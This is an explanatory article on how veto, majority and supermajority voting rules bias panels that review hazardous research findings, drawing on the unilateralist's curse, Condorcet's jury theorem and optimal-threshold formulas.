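# Veto, majority and supermajority rules in the review of hazardous findings

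## Reviewing hazardous findings as a group

Some research produces true results that could help someone cause serious harm. Before publication, a group often has to decide whether releasing such results would do more good than harm. The group may be a university committee, a government advisory board, a journal's editors, or a safety team at an artificial intelligence company. When members disagree, the outcome depends on the group's voting rule as well as on what its members know. On a nine-person panel, a single doubtful member can block release if approval must be unanimous, while a majority rule allows release even if four members object.

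### Terms

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave the usual definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or may spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause harm. A reviewer who finds a mistake in a paper has an ordinary reason to reject it, but a paper that poses an information hazard may be excellent science and dangerous because it is correct.

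Dual-use research is research whose results can be used both for protection and for deliberate harm. Much of biology loosely fits that description, so regulators have looked for a narrower class. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, quotes the long-standing American definition of "dual use research of concern", which covers life-science research reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. In July 2026, a new policy replaced the one that used this term, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a web page of ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency.

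Defensive knowledge, meaning findings that help people detect, prevent or treat a harm, is often hazardous itself. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined a team developing an HIV vaccine that accidentally creates an airborne form of the virus. If the team publishes, someone might use the discovery to build a devastating weapon, but others could use it to develop defences against such weapons. The finding is therefore both an information hazard and defensive knowledge, and the vaccine project has turned out to be dual-use research. If reviewers simply vote to publish, both groups will have access to the discovery.

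### Who reviews, and what they can decide

The author is nearly always the first reviewer. Under the policy the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, a scientist who applies for federal life-science money must first determine whether the proposed work falls into a regulated category and attest to the answer in writing. An institution that proposes or supports potentially dangerous work must set up a review entity of at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The entity and the scientist together weigh the risks against the benefits. The funding agency then checks their assessment, and a single independent body for the whole government makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. Journals come last, and the policy only encourages them to consider review procedures of their own.

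Most of these steps take place before there is a finding to release. Refusing to fund an experiment prevents the finding from being made, at least in that laboratory, while refusing to publish leaves the finding with the researchers who made it. A group can use the same voting rules for either decision. The two decisions also overlap, because an institution's plan for reducing risk can include early notice to publishers and controls on how the researchers share information.

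Advisory boards are not part of this chain. The best known is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which voted on the H5N1 influenza papers in 2012. The Meselson Center's working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, cites an argument by Snyder and colleagues that the government meant the board to be on call to give technical help with difficult experiments. They say that officials have rarely consulted it and that it has not offered this help since the H5N1 controversy.

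AI developers face a similar choice when a model, or a test of a model, produces a hazardous result. The United States Government's 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational biology unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to create or modify a dangerous organism based on the computation. Until then, the White House science office has promised only to convene a group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. So in practice, whoever produces a computational finding makes the first decision about it.

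Reviewers can release a finding, withhold it, or release part of it. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* shows how an institution might choose among these options. Reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse on a five-point scale, then use a grid of the two scores to place the project in one of four classes, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction. High-risk work may continue, but the researchers may have to omit sensitive methods or data when they publish. In rare cases the institution stops the project. Partial release can preserve much of a finding's value when the dangerous part is small and separable. Models of voting usually omit this option, so the panel can only release or withhold the finding.

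### Two ways to be wrong

A panel with two options can make two kinds of error.

| | Expected benefit of release exceeds expected harm | Expected harm of release exceeds expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel releases** | Correct release | Wrongful release |
| **Panel withholds** | Wrongful suppression | Correct withholding |

The word "expected" means that a finding's column depends on the evidence available at the time. If a panel releases a finding with a small chance of misuse and a large protective value, the release may have been correct even if someone later misuses the finding. Likewise, a panel that publishes something reckless has made a wrongful release even if nobody exploits it.

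A wrongful release and a wrongful suppression rarely do equal harm. The harm ratio is the harm done by one wrongful release divided by the harm done by one wrongful suppression. If the ratio is 20, a panel should accept a good deal of unnecessary secrecy to avoid one bad publication. However, at that ratio, a rule that causes thirty wrongful suppressions for each wrongful release it prevents does more harm than good. A high ratio therefore supports caution, but it does not by itself show that the most cautious rule is best.

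Individual reviewers err in both directions. A reviewer's hit rate is the chance of objecting to a finding that should stay private, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of objecting to one that should be published. A competent reviewer has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, but nobody who judges uncertain consequences avoids false alarms entirely. How much they matter depends on how many objections the panel needs to block a finding.

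### From voting rules to blocking thresholds

People normally describe voting rules by the approval they require, such as unanimous, two-thirds or majority. For hazardous findings, it is more convenient to count objections. The blocking threshold is the minimum number of objections that stops release. If all *n* members of a panel vote yes or no and release needs *a* approvals, the blocking threshold is *n* − *a* + 1, because only *a* − 1 members are then left to approve.

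For a panel of nine, the three common rules work out as follows.

| Rule for release | Approvals needed | Blocking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous approval | 9 | 1 |
| Two-thirds approval | 6 | 4 |
| Majority approval | 5 | 5 |

A rule with a threshold of one objection is a veto rule. Moving from unanimity to two-thirds (the first two rows) raises the threshold from one objection to four, while moving from two-thirds to a simple majority adds only one more. A supermajority rule is therefore further from unanimity than its name suggests.

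The number of objections needed to block release depends on the size of the panel. On a panel of five, the smallest institutional review entity that the American policy allows, one objection blocks release if approval must be unanimous, two if it takes a two-thirds vote, and three if it takes a majority. On a panel of ten, majority approval takes six votes, so a five-to-five tie keeps the finding private. Where release requires a fixed number of approvals, abstaining has the same effect as objecting.

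The default matters just as much, because two rules that both require a two-thirds vote can favour opposite outcomes. If a nine-member panel needs two-thirds approval to release a finding, the threshold for blocking publication is four members. The threshold rises to six if the finding is published by default and the panel needs a two-thirds vote to withhold it.

A reviewer is pivotal when their vote changes the outcome, given how the others vote. Under a veto rule, this happens only when every other member approves. Under majority approval on a panel of nine, it happens when exactly four of the other eight object.

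In serial review, several committees consider the work in turn, and any one of them can stop it. The chain therefore operates as a veto rule, with a blocking threshold of one committee, even if every committee decides by majority internally.

### The unilateralist's curse and its reverse

Much of the case for deciding as a group rests on a problem that Bostrom and colleagues named the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can take an action alone, it will happen too often. Each agent's estimate of the action's value contains some error. Even if the errors average out to zero, the most optimistic agent determines what happens, and the highest of several estimates tends to exceed the true value, by a larger margin as the number of agents grows. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder has probably overestimated the prize.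 In the HIV story, most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. This can happen even if he is as unselfish, careful and well informed as his colleagues, because he made the most favourable estimate and was free to act on it.

An obvious remedy is to have a group decide instead of an individual. In the early 2000s, after two published studies that some people thought could help in developing biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for results especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that this agreement, although it had no legal force, may have helped to counter the unilateralist's curse. But a screening panel also needs a voting rule, and if any member can stop a paper, an individual's power to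 publish has been replaced by an individual's power to block publication.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016) notes that a similar problem arises when any one member of a group can spoil an initiative that needs everyone's cooperation, and calls such cases "formally equivalent to the original unilateralist curse, with merely the sign reversed." Suppose that releasing a finding would do some good, and that reviewers are as likely to underestimate its value as to overestimate it. Under a veto rule, the finding is released only if even the lowest estimate is positive. The lowest of several estimates tends to be below the true value, just as the highest tends to be above it. If errors are symmetric, a group with vetoes will wrongly block a finding worth +1 exactly as often as the same number of agents who can each act alone will wrongly carry out an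 action worth −1.

One example of a veto comes from Norse mythology. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to give back the dead god Baldr if everything in the world would weep for him. Everything did except one giantess, Þökk, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. Another example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto any non-procedural resolution. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to block new states from joining the UN.

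Neither example is clearly a case of honest error. The myth shows how one refusal can outweigh everyone else's agreement, but nobody in it misjudges the common good. Some Security Council vetoes presumably reflect national interest, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged. Others may reflect a different view of what would benefit everyone, and governments often defend their vetoes in those terms. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution on Israeli settlements on the ground that the resolution would impede peace talks. Another of the paper's examples, a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it, is a closer parallel to a review panel. The mathematical argument does not depend on any of these cases, since it assumes that everyone involved means well.

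The equivalence concerns only how often the errors occur, and one error may be worse than the other. A panel can reconsider a refusal later but cannot recall a published finding. A veto also has little effect if another laboratory is free to publish the same result. These differences affect how much weight each error should get, and they can justify a threshold below a majority. They do not correct the bias, because under a veto the panel's decision still follows its most pessimistic member.

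### Naming the reverse case

Bostrom and colleagues extended the term "unilateralist's curse" to cover spoiling as well as acting, but said that they would sometimes mention only acting for simplicity. A reader could easily notice the warning against rash publication and miss the one against rash refusal.

Davis (2020) objected to that one-sided use in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Davis had seen people cite the curse as a reason for censorship and suspected that some of them were really protecting an interest group. He applied the 2016 paper to editorial control. An author who publishes a post that other forum members think harmful is acting unilaterally. So is a member of a board of pre-readers who censors a post that the rest think is fine, which is possible when the board has a blocking threshold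 of one. The title is a little misleading, since a heckler's veto ordinarily means silencing a speaker by disruption or loud offence.

As an alternative, Davis suggested that the forum's up- and downvotes might check rash authors well enough if the penalty for a downvoted post was enough to prevent the harm. That is plausible for most blog posts, but it fails for hazardous findings because readers can vote only after reading the post, so a review panel has to vote before publication.

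A later LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, went further and disputed how much the original curse matters. It argues that unilateral action does far more good than harm in most fields, and that in dangerous ones, such as weapons technology, the risks are already widely understood and altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor. Bostrom and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They conceded that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. They also discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They replied that successes may be more memorable than failures, but accepted that where a group is already biased against acting alone, more pressure to conform makes matters worse.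 Whether reviewers should defer to others therefore depends on the institution's existing bias, and a body that gives every reviewer a veto is already biased towards refusal.

The name "bureaucrat's curse" comes from *EA and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022), an essay about charitable funding in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The movement's funds had grown very quickly at the time. MacAskill, who credited Nick Beckstead for the phrase in a footnote, used it for a situation in which everyone has a veto over everyone else's actions, so the most pessimistic decision-maker determines what happens. This is the spoiling case of 2016 under a more memorable name, with no new result.

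MacAskill also wrote that the problem arises without any formal rule. When people ask for feedback on a plan and one person objects strongly, he said, it feels irresponsible to go ahead, even when they should. This was his personal impression of new projects in one community, so it is weak evidence about scientific review. If it holds there too, a panel whose rules require five objections may in practice stop at the first forceful one.

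## How a veto for every reviewer biases a panel against release

A panel that stops at the first objection, whether by rule or by habit, will withhold many findings that most of its members would release. Reversing the signs in Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse shows how large this effect is.

### The noisy-estimate model

Let *V* be the true net value of releasing a finding, meaning its expected benefit minus its expected harm. If *V* is above zero, the panel should release the finding. None of the *N* reviewers knows *V*. Each of them sees *V* plus an error, and the errors are independent and average zero. A reviewer objects if the resulting estimate is below zero, which happens when the error is below −*V*. If *F*(*x*) is the chance of an error below *x*, the chance that one reviewer objects is

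*p* = *F*(−*V*).

When *V* is positive, every objection is a mistake, so *p* is the reviewer's false-alarm rate. Under a veto rule, the panel releases the finding only if all *N* reviewers approve. Each approves with probability 1 − *p*, and because the errors are independent, all of them approve with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of a block is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose *V* is +1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each reviewer then wrongly objects 15.9% of the time. A panel of five with a veto rule wrongly blocks the finding about 58% of the time, and a panel of nine about 79% of the time. If the panel of five decides by majority, wrongly blocking the finding takes at least three mistaken objections, which happens about 3% of the time.

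Each of these reviewers judges the finding correctly about five times in six, and none is biased towards caution. The panel is biased because, under the veto rule, its decision depends only on the lowest estimate. The lowest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value, and the lowest of nine is 1.49 below it. A five-member panel therefore acts on an estimate that averages −0.16 when the finding's true value is +1.

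Economists have found the same concentration of power when people disagree about what they want rather than about the facts. In the model of *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024), someone who needs every agent's consent to a project only has to persuade the agent who values it least. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, similarly found that in international bodies that decide by consensus, the member least willing to let a proposal pass determines how demanding it can be, however many others oppose it. Excluding reviewers with a personal stake does not solve the problem, because when reviewers make honest errors, the decision still falls to one of them.

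The table shows how often a panel wrongly blocks findings of different value. The unit of value is the standard deviation of the reviewers' errors.

| True value of the finding | One reviewer | Majority of five | Veto, five reviewers | Veto, nine reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 30.9% | 17.5% | 84.2% | 96.4% |
| +1 | 15.9% | 3.1% | 57.8% | 78.9% |
| +2 | 2.3% | 0.01% | 10.9% | 18.7% |

A veto panel usually releases findings of very high value and blocks most that are only slightly worth releasing. Wrongly blocking a marginal finding does little harm, so a panel of five loses the most on average at a value of about +1, where it still often blocks the finding and the finding is valuable enough for that to matter. How often the panel wrongly blocks a finding also depends on how uncertain the reviewers are. If their errors were twice as large, the rates in the table's first row would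 apply to a finding worth +1, and five reviewers with vetoes would block it 84% of the time.

Adding reviewers makes a mistaken veto more likely. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the 2016 paper, proved that the chance of at least one mistaken act approaches certainty as the number of agents grows. The proof also applies to vetoes, since the chance that no reviewer objects, (1 − *p*)^*N*, shrinks towards zero if *p* is above zero. The only exception is a finding so valuable that no reviewer could misjudge it badly enough to object.

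In return, a veto gives strong protection against wrongful release. If the finding is worth −1, all five reviewers must make the same mistake before the panel releases it, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. A majority of five releases it about 3% of the time. But the veto also raises the risk of wrongful suppression from 3% to 58%. Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on the harm ratio and on how many of the findings are dangerous.

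### Several approvals in a row

The same arithmetic applies to serial review, with stages in place of reviewers. Suppose work must pass five stages, each of which wrongly stops 10% of the good work that reaches it. If the mistakes are independent, 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the good work passes all five stages, and the process stops the other 41%.

Even when each stage decides by majority, a chain of stages can wrongly block a finding far more often than a single vote of all the reviewers would. A committee of five that decides by majority wrongly blocks the +1 finding 3.1% of the time, but a chain of five such committees blocks it 14.6% of the time, nearly as often as one reviewer working alone. A single majority vote of all 25 reviewers would wrongly block it about three times in 100,000.

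Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compared two ways of organising a pair of managers. In a hierarchy, a project needs the approval of both, while in a polyarchy either manager can accept it alone. A hierarchy is more useful when managers often approve bad projects, and a polyarchy is more useful when they often reject good ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) noted in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that when a committee of fixed size requires more consensus, it accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

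Organisations often divide an evaluation among specialists, such as technical, marketing and financial staff. Sah warned that if each group has a veto, new ideas may be blocked. He suspected that reviewers are especially likely to reject very good projects when the work is unfamiliar, because they have few past cases for comparison. His examples include a paper by Black and Scholes on pricing financial derivatives, which two economics journals rejected before one of them eventually accepted it. The paper became a landmark, but an anecdote about a success is weak evidence of how often such rejections are mistaken. Hazardous findings are often unfamiliar too, so Sah's warning also applies to an institution that gives separate vetoes to its biosafety, security and legal reviewers.

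The 41% figure also assumes that the stages make independent mistakes and that rejected projects can't be resubmitted. If all five stages would stop the same good projects, the chain loses only 10% of good work, and if their mistakes never overlap, it loses 50%. If the stages' mistakes are independent but each stage gives a rejected project one new, independent review, each stage wrongly stops 1% of good work instead of 10%, and the chain stops about 5%.

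Political scientists had a similar dispute about the Pressman–Wildavsky model, in which government programmes need so many clearances that any success seems surprising. Alexander (1989) concluded in *Improbable Implementation* that this result depends on the model's assumptions and computations, and that its probabilities have no empirical basis. The 10% used here is likewise only an illustration of how errors accumulate, not an estimate of how often real review bodies make them.

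One remedy is for each stage to be more lenient than a reviewer who decides alone. Sah reported that a manager in a hierarchy should typically accept a project at a lower estimated profit than a manager in a polyarchy, whose approval is final. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gave the example of a researcher whose computer screening finds a molecule that might treat malaria but also flags possible side effects. Armstrong argued that the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because many later stages exist to find such problems. The argument is weaker for publication decisions if the later stages are less thorough than drug trials, or if everyone assumes that someone else will catch the danger.

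### The pessimist's correction

A thoughtful reviewer can also correct for the bias on a single panel. A veto changes the outcome only when everyone else approves, so the reviewer should judge the finding's worth as if every colleague had approved it. That means assuming that their own estimate is the most pessimistic in the group. Careful bidders at auctions similarly lower their bids to allow for the chance that they have made the highest estimate.

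Suppose that the values of findings and the errors in reviewers' estimates both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer on a panel of four estimates that a finding is worth −0.5. On that evidence alone, its expected value is −0.25, and objecting looks right. But if the other three reviewers have each taken their own estimates at face value and approved, the expected value rises to about +0.5. The reviewer's objection changes the outcome only when the other three approve, and in that case it would probably be a mistake.

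Bostrom and colleagues calculated how far agents should adjust their decisions if they all do so. When any agent can act alone, each of two agents should act only if they estimate the value of acting at above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at above 1. For vetoes, the signs reverse, so each of two reviewers should object only to a finding that seems worse than −0.54, and each of four only to one that seems worse than −1. A member of a four-person panel should therefore approve some findings that look harmful to them.

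These cut-offs assume the same normal distributions as the example above. They also assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, and that all reviewers know this and use the same cut-off. Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that when identical agents cannot communicate, the best strategy for all of them to share is also an equilibrium, so no agent can improve the expected result by changing only its own strategy.

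A reviewer who makes the correction alone achieves little, because the others can still veto. Four reviewers who take their estimates at face value block the +1 finding 50% of the time. If only one of them adopts the cut-off of −1, they still block it 42% of the time.

Real reviewers could not calculate these cut-offs precisely. They may not know how many other people can block the work, and according to the 2013 version, they will probably start from different assumptions and share some of their information. Bostrom and colleagues thought people typically could not do the full calculation. Reviewers can more easily adjust in the right direction. As Armstrong put it in 2016, if any one of many actors can block a project, each should raise their estimate of its benefit.

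### Deferring to the rest of the panel

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative, the "principle of conformity". Under this principle, people who want to serve the common good, and who could undertake or spoil an initiative alone, should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias if everyone did the same. The paper's slogan for this kind of deference is "comply in action, defy in thought", since they need not change their minds about the initiative.

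Under this rule, a reviewer with a veto objects only if most of the panel would probably object too. The rule works best when reviewers can predict one another's views. It still helps somewhat when they overestimate how many colleagues agree with them, as long as the most pessimistic reviewers realise that they are pessimistic. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill similarly recommended following the majority view when people with shared goals disagree about whether a project is a good idea.

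The paper also suggests deferring to existing institutions, but only where universal deference would remove the bias. A review board that requires unanimity does not meet this condition, because its members can all follow the rules and still suppress too many findings.

Bostrom and colleagues compared several strategies for a group of five. Majority voting came close to the result all-knowing agents would achieve. A deliberately silly rule, under which the tallest person decides, did nearly as well as the corrected cut-offs. It removes the group's bias because height has nothing to do with optimism, but the decision is still subject to one person's mistakes. They also considered pooling everyone's information, which in this model means averaging the estimates. The table applies the same strategies to a review panel of five, for which the corrected cut-off is about −1.13.

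| How five reviewers decide | Wrongly block a finding worth +1 | Wrongly release a finding worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, estimates taken at face value | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Veto, corrected cut-off | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| One designated reviewer decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The correction removes most of the veto's bias against release, but also most of its extra protection. With that much correction, the panel makes both kinds of error more often than it would under a simple majority rule. Reviewers who intend to correct themselves this thoroughly would do better to change the voting rule.

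Averaging beats majority voting because it uses how strongly each reviewer feels as well as which side they are on. But it requires reviewers to put honest numbers on consequences that are hard to compare. Sharing the underlying information is also harder when it is hazardous, and people often still disagree after a full briefing.

All the reviewers in this model are equally accurate, so it leaves out the best reason to listen to a lone objector, which is that she may know something the others do not. A virologist, for example, may be the only reviewer to notice a route to misuse. If she follows the principle of conformity without speaking up, the panel never learns of it. She should first explain the danger to her colleagues, and consider deferring only if they understand it and still disagree. Deferring is much harder to justify if she cannot explain the danger without spreading the hazard.

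### Where the symmetry breaks down

Appeals offset part of the veto's bias. If a second panel of five, whose errors are independent of the first panel's, reconsiders every vetoed finding, the chance of wrongly blocking the +1 finding falls from 58% to 33%. A third panel would lower it to 19%. The extra hearings hardly increase the risk from a finding worth −1, since each veto panel releases it only once in 10,000 cases. This advantage of vetoes depends on the panels' errors being independent, and the same reviewers with the same evidence will probably make the same mistake. Even a successful appeal takes time.

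A veto also fails when outsiders reach the same result, as happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues used this as an example of the unilateralist's curse.

When several groups hold the same finding, there is a good argument for strict rules within each group. Suppose three laboratories, each with a five-member panel, independently reach a finding worth −1. The chance that at least one panel releases it is 9% if the panels decide by majority and about 0.03% if they use vetoes. A finding worth +1 would still have an 81% chance of release by at least one veto panel, because it gets three chances. This agrees with Sah's result that evaluators should be stricter when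 any one of them can accept a project. But a panel often does not know whether anyone else has the finding. If nobody does, there is a 58% chance that its veto rule will block a finding worth +1.

The model also assumes that reviewers' estimates centre on the true value. If every reviewer underestimates findings by half a standard deviation, a five-member veto panel blocks the +1 finding 84% of the time. The bias also makes majority voting less accurate, but a majority of five blocks the finding only 17.5% of the time. If every reviewer instead overestimates by a full standard deviation, a majority of five releases a finding worth −1 half the time, while a veto panel releases it only 3% of the time.

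Shared optimism among reviewers is a realistic worry for dangerous research. Armstrong wrote in 2016 that when critics challenged experiments on flu viruses, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with closely aligned priorities. A veto could be useful on such a panel, particularly if one member has a different outlook. Armstrong also pointed out that rare disasters leave little data, so people who use different models reach very different conclusions. Wider disagreement makes a mistaken veto more likely when any reviewer can block release, just as it makes a rash release more likely when anyone can publish.

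Finally, people who hold a veto do not always use it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists pressures that keep people from acting against a group, including loyalty, conformity, and the fear of losing funding or promotion. The post is about people who want to act alone, but a lone objector may feel the same pressures. In the model of van Elteren and Kleshnina, a member who would gain by blocking a proposal may still let it pass, because a veto could lose them cooperation later. A reviewer who withholds a veto for this reason behaves somewhat like one with a lower cut-off.

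Any consultative member present at an Antarctic Treaty meeting can block a substantive measure, but the treaty's records suggest that a body with universal vetoes can still be productive. Van Elteren and Kleshnina examined 366 proposals submitted since 1991. Members adopted 80% of the proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting where they first appeared, but only 38% of the proposals for new ones. In 2025, for example, they approved a revised management plan for an emperor penguin colony while still disagreeing about special protection for the species. These members are governments with competing interests, and new proposals may be more contentious, so the gap does not measure the effect of honest error. It does suggest that a veto rule hinders new arrangements more than revisions to existing ones. On a review panel that treats secrecy as the default, releasing any unpublished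 finding is a new arrangement.

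## How many objections should block release

One objection is usually too few to block a finding. The right number for a given panel depends on how often its reviewers recognise a hazard, how often they raise a false alarm, what proportion of the findings they see is hazardous, and how much more harm a wrongful release does than a wrongful suppression.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a panel has *n* independent reviewers, each with hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*. Call a finding hazardous if the panel should withhold it and safe if the panel should release it. Let *π* be the share of findings reaching the panel that are hazardous, and *R* the harm ratio.

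If *b* reviewers object, the other *n* − *b* approve. A hazardous finding produces that particular pattern of votes with probability *h*^*b* · (1 − *h*)^(*n* − *b*), and a safe finding produces it with probability *f*^*b* · (1 − *f*)^(*n* − *b*). The ratio of these two probabilities measures how strongly the votes point to a hazard. Multiplying it by *π*/(1 − *π*), the odds of a hazard before anyone voted, gives the odds after the vote. Because a wrongful release does *R* times as much harm as a wrongful suppression, the panel should block the finding when those odds are greater than 1/*R*. In full, it should block when

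[*π*/(1 − *π*)] · *R* · (*h*/*f*)^*b* · [(1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*)]^(*n* − *b*) > 1.

Turning one approval into an objection multiplies the left side by *h*(1 − *f*)/[*f*(1 − *h*)]. That factor is above 1 if reviewers object to hazardous findings more often than to safe ones, so the left side rises with every objection. The best blocking threshold is the smallest *b* that satisfies the inequality. Solving for *b* gives

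*b* > {*n* · ln[(1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*)] − ln[*Rπ*/(1 − *π*)]} / ln{*h*(1 − *f*)/[*f*(1 − *h*)]}.

Economists have known this result for decades. In 1982, Nitzan and Paroush studied the best way to combine votes on two options. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derived the general rule in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz worked out the best level of consensus for committees that assess projects, taking into account the cost of the assessments.

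*Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) gives a proof that also covers members of unequal skill, whose votes should carry unequal weight. One of its examples is a panel of doctors deciding whether a patient should have a risky operation. The doctors agree on how bad each mistake would be but disagree about the patient's chances. The formula applies to a review panel only if its members also agree on how bad each mistake would be. If they hold different values of *R*, no single threshold is best for all of them.

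### A panel of nine

Suppose nine reviewers each object to 80% of hazardous findings and 20% of safe ones, and one finding in ten is hazardous. Changing one reviewer's approval to an objection then multiplies the odds that the finding is hazardous by 16. The table shows how often each threshold leads to each kind of error, and the range of harm ratios for which it does the least harm.

| Objections needed to block | Approvals needed to release | Safe findings wrongly blocked | Hazardous findings wrongly released | Best if the harm ratio is between |
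|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (unanimity) | 87% | 0.00005% | 147,456 and 2.4 million |
| 2 | 8 | 56% | 0.002% | 9,216 and 147,456 |
| 3 | 7 | 26% | 0.03% | 576 and 9,216 |
| 4 | 6 (two-thirds) | 8.6% | 0.3% | 36 and 576 |
| 5 | 5 (majority) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.25 and 36 |

Lowering the threshold by one objection requires a harm ratio 16 times higher. This factor depends only on *h* and *f*, so it would be the same for a larger or smaller panel with the same skills.

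A majority is the best rule for this panel even if a wrongful release does 30 times as much harm as a wrongful suppression. There are nine safe findings for every hazardous one, so a stricter rule has many more chances to suppress a safe finding than to stop a hazardous one. If half of the findings were hazardous, perhaps because someone had already screened out harmless ones, every ratio in the table would be one-ninth as large, and a two-thirds rule would be best from a ratio of 4 upwards. A panel that sees every paper an institute produces should therefore require more objections to block release than one that sees only papers already flagged as worrying.

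### When one objection should be enough

A veto differs from a two-objection threshold only when exactly one reviewer objects. With nine reviewers, a safe finding draws exactly one objection 30% of the time, while a hazardous finding does so about once in 54,000 cases. Since safe findings are nine times as common, a finding with a single objection is 147,456 times as likely to be safe as hazardous. Blocking it makes sense only if a wrongful release would do more than 147,456 times as much harm as a wrongful suppression.

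Vetoes are easier to justify on small panels, because fewer colleagues disagree with a lone objector. Suppose one finding in ten is hazardous and reviewers judge independently, each with an 80% chance of being right. On a panel of five, a veto is best if releasing a hazardous finding is more than 576 times as harmful as withholding a safe one. On a panel of three, the threshold is 36 times. An institution that moves a decision from three reviewers to nine and keeps the veto makes its policy much stricter, probably without intending to.

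Most findings have a ratio far below 147,456, but one that could cause a pandemic might reach it. Suppose that wrongly suppressing a useful medical finding leads to 50 deaths, and that wrongly releasing a dangerous one causes a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The ratio is then 200,000, which is high enough to justify giving each of nine reviewers a veto. If the release has only a 1% chance of leading to that pandemic, the ratio falls to 2,000. The best threshold for a panel of nine is then three objections, though a panel of five should still use a veto. These numbers are invented, and real ones are difficult to estimate, but the example shows that choosing a threshold requires some estimate of how probable the worst case is, even when it would be catastrophic.

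The usual argument for unanimity is that publication is irreversible, and Bostrom and colleagues noted that irreversibility makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Irreversibility is a good reason for a high harm ratio, but once included in the ratio, it gives no further reason to lower the number of objections needed to block release.

Precautionary arguments can also support a ban on release rather than a veto. For the panel of nine, a veto is best only up to a ratio of about 2.4 million. Above that, even nine approvals are not enough evidence to release a finding, so the panel should withhold everything it sees. Treating the possible harm as unlimited therefore makes a vote unnecessary.

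A better argument for a veto is that some hazards are harder to see than others. The formula assumes that every reviewer has the same 80% chance of catching any hazardous finding. If that chance is only 50% for one in every hundred hazardous findings, a lone objection is much more likely to be right, and the ratio needed to justify a veto on a panel of nine falls from 147,456 to about 14,000. That is still very high, but the tenfold drop shows how much the formula's extreme values depend on simple assumptions about the reviewers.

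### The case for a majority

The classic argument for majority rule is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If every member of a group judges independently and is right more than half the time, a majority vote is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2%, and a majority of nine 98.0%. If the members are usually wrong, a larger group is less accurate.

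Bostrom and colleagues described the unilateralist's curse as the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. Adding reviewers makes a majority vote more accurate but also makes a mistaken veto more likely.

In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998) tested voting rules on groups of five and seven people. Each member looked at a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. The groups performed best under a simple majority, did worse as the rule became stricter, and did worst when the vote had to be unanimous. A mathematical model of ideal groups showed the same pattern.

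In this experiment, the unanimity rule applied to reporting a signal, but the same arithmetic applies to approving a release. The experiment measured accuracy, so it does not show that majority rule is best for hazardous findings. A slightly less accurate rule can be better if it avoids the more harmful error. Some members became more willing to report a signal when the rule was stricter, which suggests that people partly compensate for a demanding rule, but unanimity was still the least accurate.

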